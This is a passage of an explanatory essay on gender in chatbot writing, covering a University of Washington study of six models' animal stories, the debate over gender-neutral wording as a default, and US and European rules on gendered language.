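OpenAI says the method is now part of its standard evaluations. Companies publish some of their bias results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, includes results from BBQ, which *BiasFreeBench* also used. Neither BBQ nor the name study counts how many women appear in a model's stories.

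### Talking animals in children's stories

UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of gender in stories about animals. The researchers gave six models the opening of a story, such as "And then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving…". They used seven animals and four settings, varied the amount of randomness, and collected 23,800 continuations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and OLMo 3.

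Of the characters, 57% had no gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. Cats were female most often, at 7%, while 96% of birds had no gender. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its characters male and Gemini 63%. Claude produced the most female characters, at 4% of its total. In OLMo's stories, 85% of the characters had no gender and 12% were male.

Human authors favour male animals too. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, had earlier examined 300 popular children's books. Of the 13 most common animals in them, most were usually male. Cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female, but frogs and wolves were "he" more than 90% of the time. When 1,300 people completed similar story openings, every animal was more likely to be male.

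Most of the characters were neutral, but 41 of the 43 with a gender (about 95%) were male. The two counts that researchers use for gendered words therefore give opposite impressions, and a developer who counted only gendered wording would see the result as a success.

Walsh hypothesizes that companies have almost eliminated female animals by using neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. For example, if 70 of every 100 characters would otherwise be male and 30 female, neutral wording would have to replace a far larger share of the female characters than of the male ones to be the cause.

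| Case | Male | Female | No gender | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without neutral wording (invented) | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| 57% of each gender made neutral | 30 | 13 | 57 | 70% |
| What the six models wrote | 41 | 2 | 57 | 95% |

If the models had neutralised both genders at the same rate, about 13 female characters would have remained. To get from the hypothetical starting point to the observed result, the models would have had to neutralise 93% of the female characters but only 41% of the male ones. Alternatively, the models might have made nearly all the animals male even without neutralising any. English speakers also routinely call animals "it", so some of the neutral wording may not result from company policy.

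The study can't show which of these explanations is right because it doesn't compare versions of the same models that differ only in their training on neutral wording. Observing finished products can show what a particular model writes in response to particular prompts, and how often, but not which step of training was responsible. Comparing an old model with its successor doesn't show this either, because a company changes the data, the size and the training method at the same time.

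OLMo's developers publish successive versions of the model from the training process. Gadhia and colleagues used them to show that fine-tuning made OLMo 3 write more women in stories about workers. Running the animal prompts on the same versions would show whether female animals disappeared during fine-tuning or were scarce from the start. In either case, the finished model writes few female animals, so whatever increased the number of women among workers apparently did little to increase the number of female bears and pigs.

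The results are good evidence that leading models from late 2025 still had a strong male imbalance, but weaker evidence about the models people use now, because OpenAI had removed both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT by March 2026, before the team presented its findings in June. The prompts were also short and did not mention a child. Parents who ask for a story about their daughter's favourite rabbit may well get a female rabbit.

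### The dispute over neutral wording as a default

People argue about neutral wording as if it were a single policy, but the merits depend on what the chatbot knows about the person.

The case for "they" is most convincing when the person is real and the chatbot has no information about their gender, as with Google's investor. "They" makes no assumption about gender, so it avoids the error "he" makes with every investor who isn't a man. The chatbot gains nothing by guessing that would justify those errors, even in an occupation dominated by men, where "he" would usually be right. A better objection than accuracy here is that "they" can be unclear.

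Once a conversation has established someone's gender, neutral wording removes correct information, as when a chatbot changes "she" to "they" for a nurse called Anna. People with very different politics can object to this, including someone who dislikes gender-neutral language on principle and a transgender woman who has told the chatbot to call her "she".

Invented characters raise a different problem, because a chatbot has no facts about their gender to get wrong. If it avoids gender whenever a prompt leaves it open, it never makes the carpenter a woman. The experiments with readers suggest that many people will then picture a man, at least where the job has a male image. The complaint that neutral wording erases women is therefore strongest for fiction and worked examples, and the animal stories show how few female characters can remain. Varied characters would work better in these cases.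 Leaving the choice to patterns in the training text produces a particular picture of who does which job, as does deliberately making some carpenters women, which some people will regard as political.

When a text belongs to the user, a tool that replaces words without asking can override a deliberate choice. A novelist who writes "chairman" in a story set in 1950, for example, probably chose the word. Google Docs left the decision to the writer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for users' freedom among the purposes of its rules, and Anthropic lets operators change Claude's default terminology.

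The charge that chatbots impose politics is partly about scale. A newspaper's style guide affects its own pages, whereas a chatbot's default wording can shape many people's letters and essays at once. Any default is open to this charge, since "chairman" and "chairperson" each strike some readers as political. Letting people change the default makes it less of an imposition, provided they know they can and the chatbot saves their choice. A sensible policy would use neutral wording for people whose gender is unknown, keep established pronouns, vary invented characters, and leave the user's own words alone unless asked to change them.

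### Government rules in the United States and Europe

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

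The order criticizes, as one example, a model that would not misgender a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI had already published its rule that a model should answer "Yes" when asked whether misgendering someone would be acceptable in that case.

The order does not ban "they" or prescribe any pronoun. It matters more for efforts to balance gender, because it lists manipulating "racial or sexual representation" in a model's output as objectionable. A developer who trained a model to make half of all fictional carpenters women might have to explain why that isn't manipulation. Neutral wording doesn't specify a sex, so it seems less likely to be challenged, although an agency could object if it suppressed relevant facts about men and women.

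The order applies to what the government buys, so a company can still sell the public a model that federal agencies would reject. Maintaining two versions costs money, though, and some companies may prefer to adapt the one they have. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. The guidance relies largely on documents from the seller, such as usage policies and descriptions of the model, and on a channel for users to report bad answers. Published rules like the Model Spec could help a company meet such requirements, but they describe how a model is meant to behave. An agency would still have to test the model to find out how it treats Mike and Maria.

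European rules on gendered wording mostly cover public bodies rather than chatbots. The European Parliament's guidelines have recommended gender-neutral language since 2008. In France, a 2017 circular from the prime minister told ministries not to use contracted forms with dots in official texts, but asked them to use feminine titles for women and to write "le candidat ou la candidate" (the male or female candidate) in job notices. The education ministry restricted the dotted forms in schools in 2021. Bavaria has banned its authorities, schools and universities from using the gender star and similar spellings since April 2024.

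A chatbot that helps a Bavarian official write a letter would therefore have to avoid "Lehrer*innen" for teachers, but could use the gender-neutral "Lehrkräfte" (teaching staff) or the pair "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer". A university elsewhere in Germany may expect the star, so a company that sells the same chatbot to both can't use one form for all its German text.
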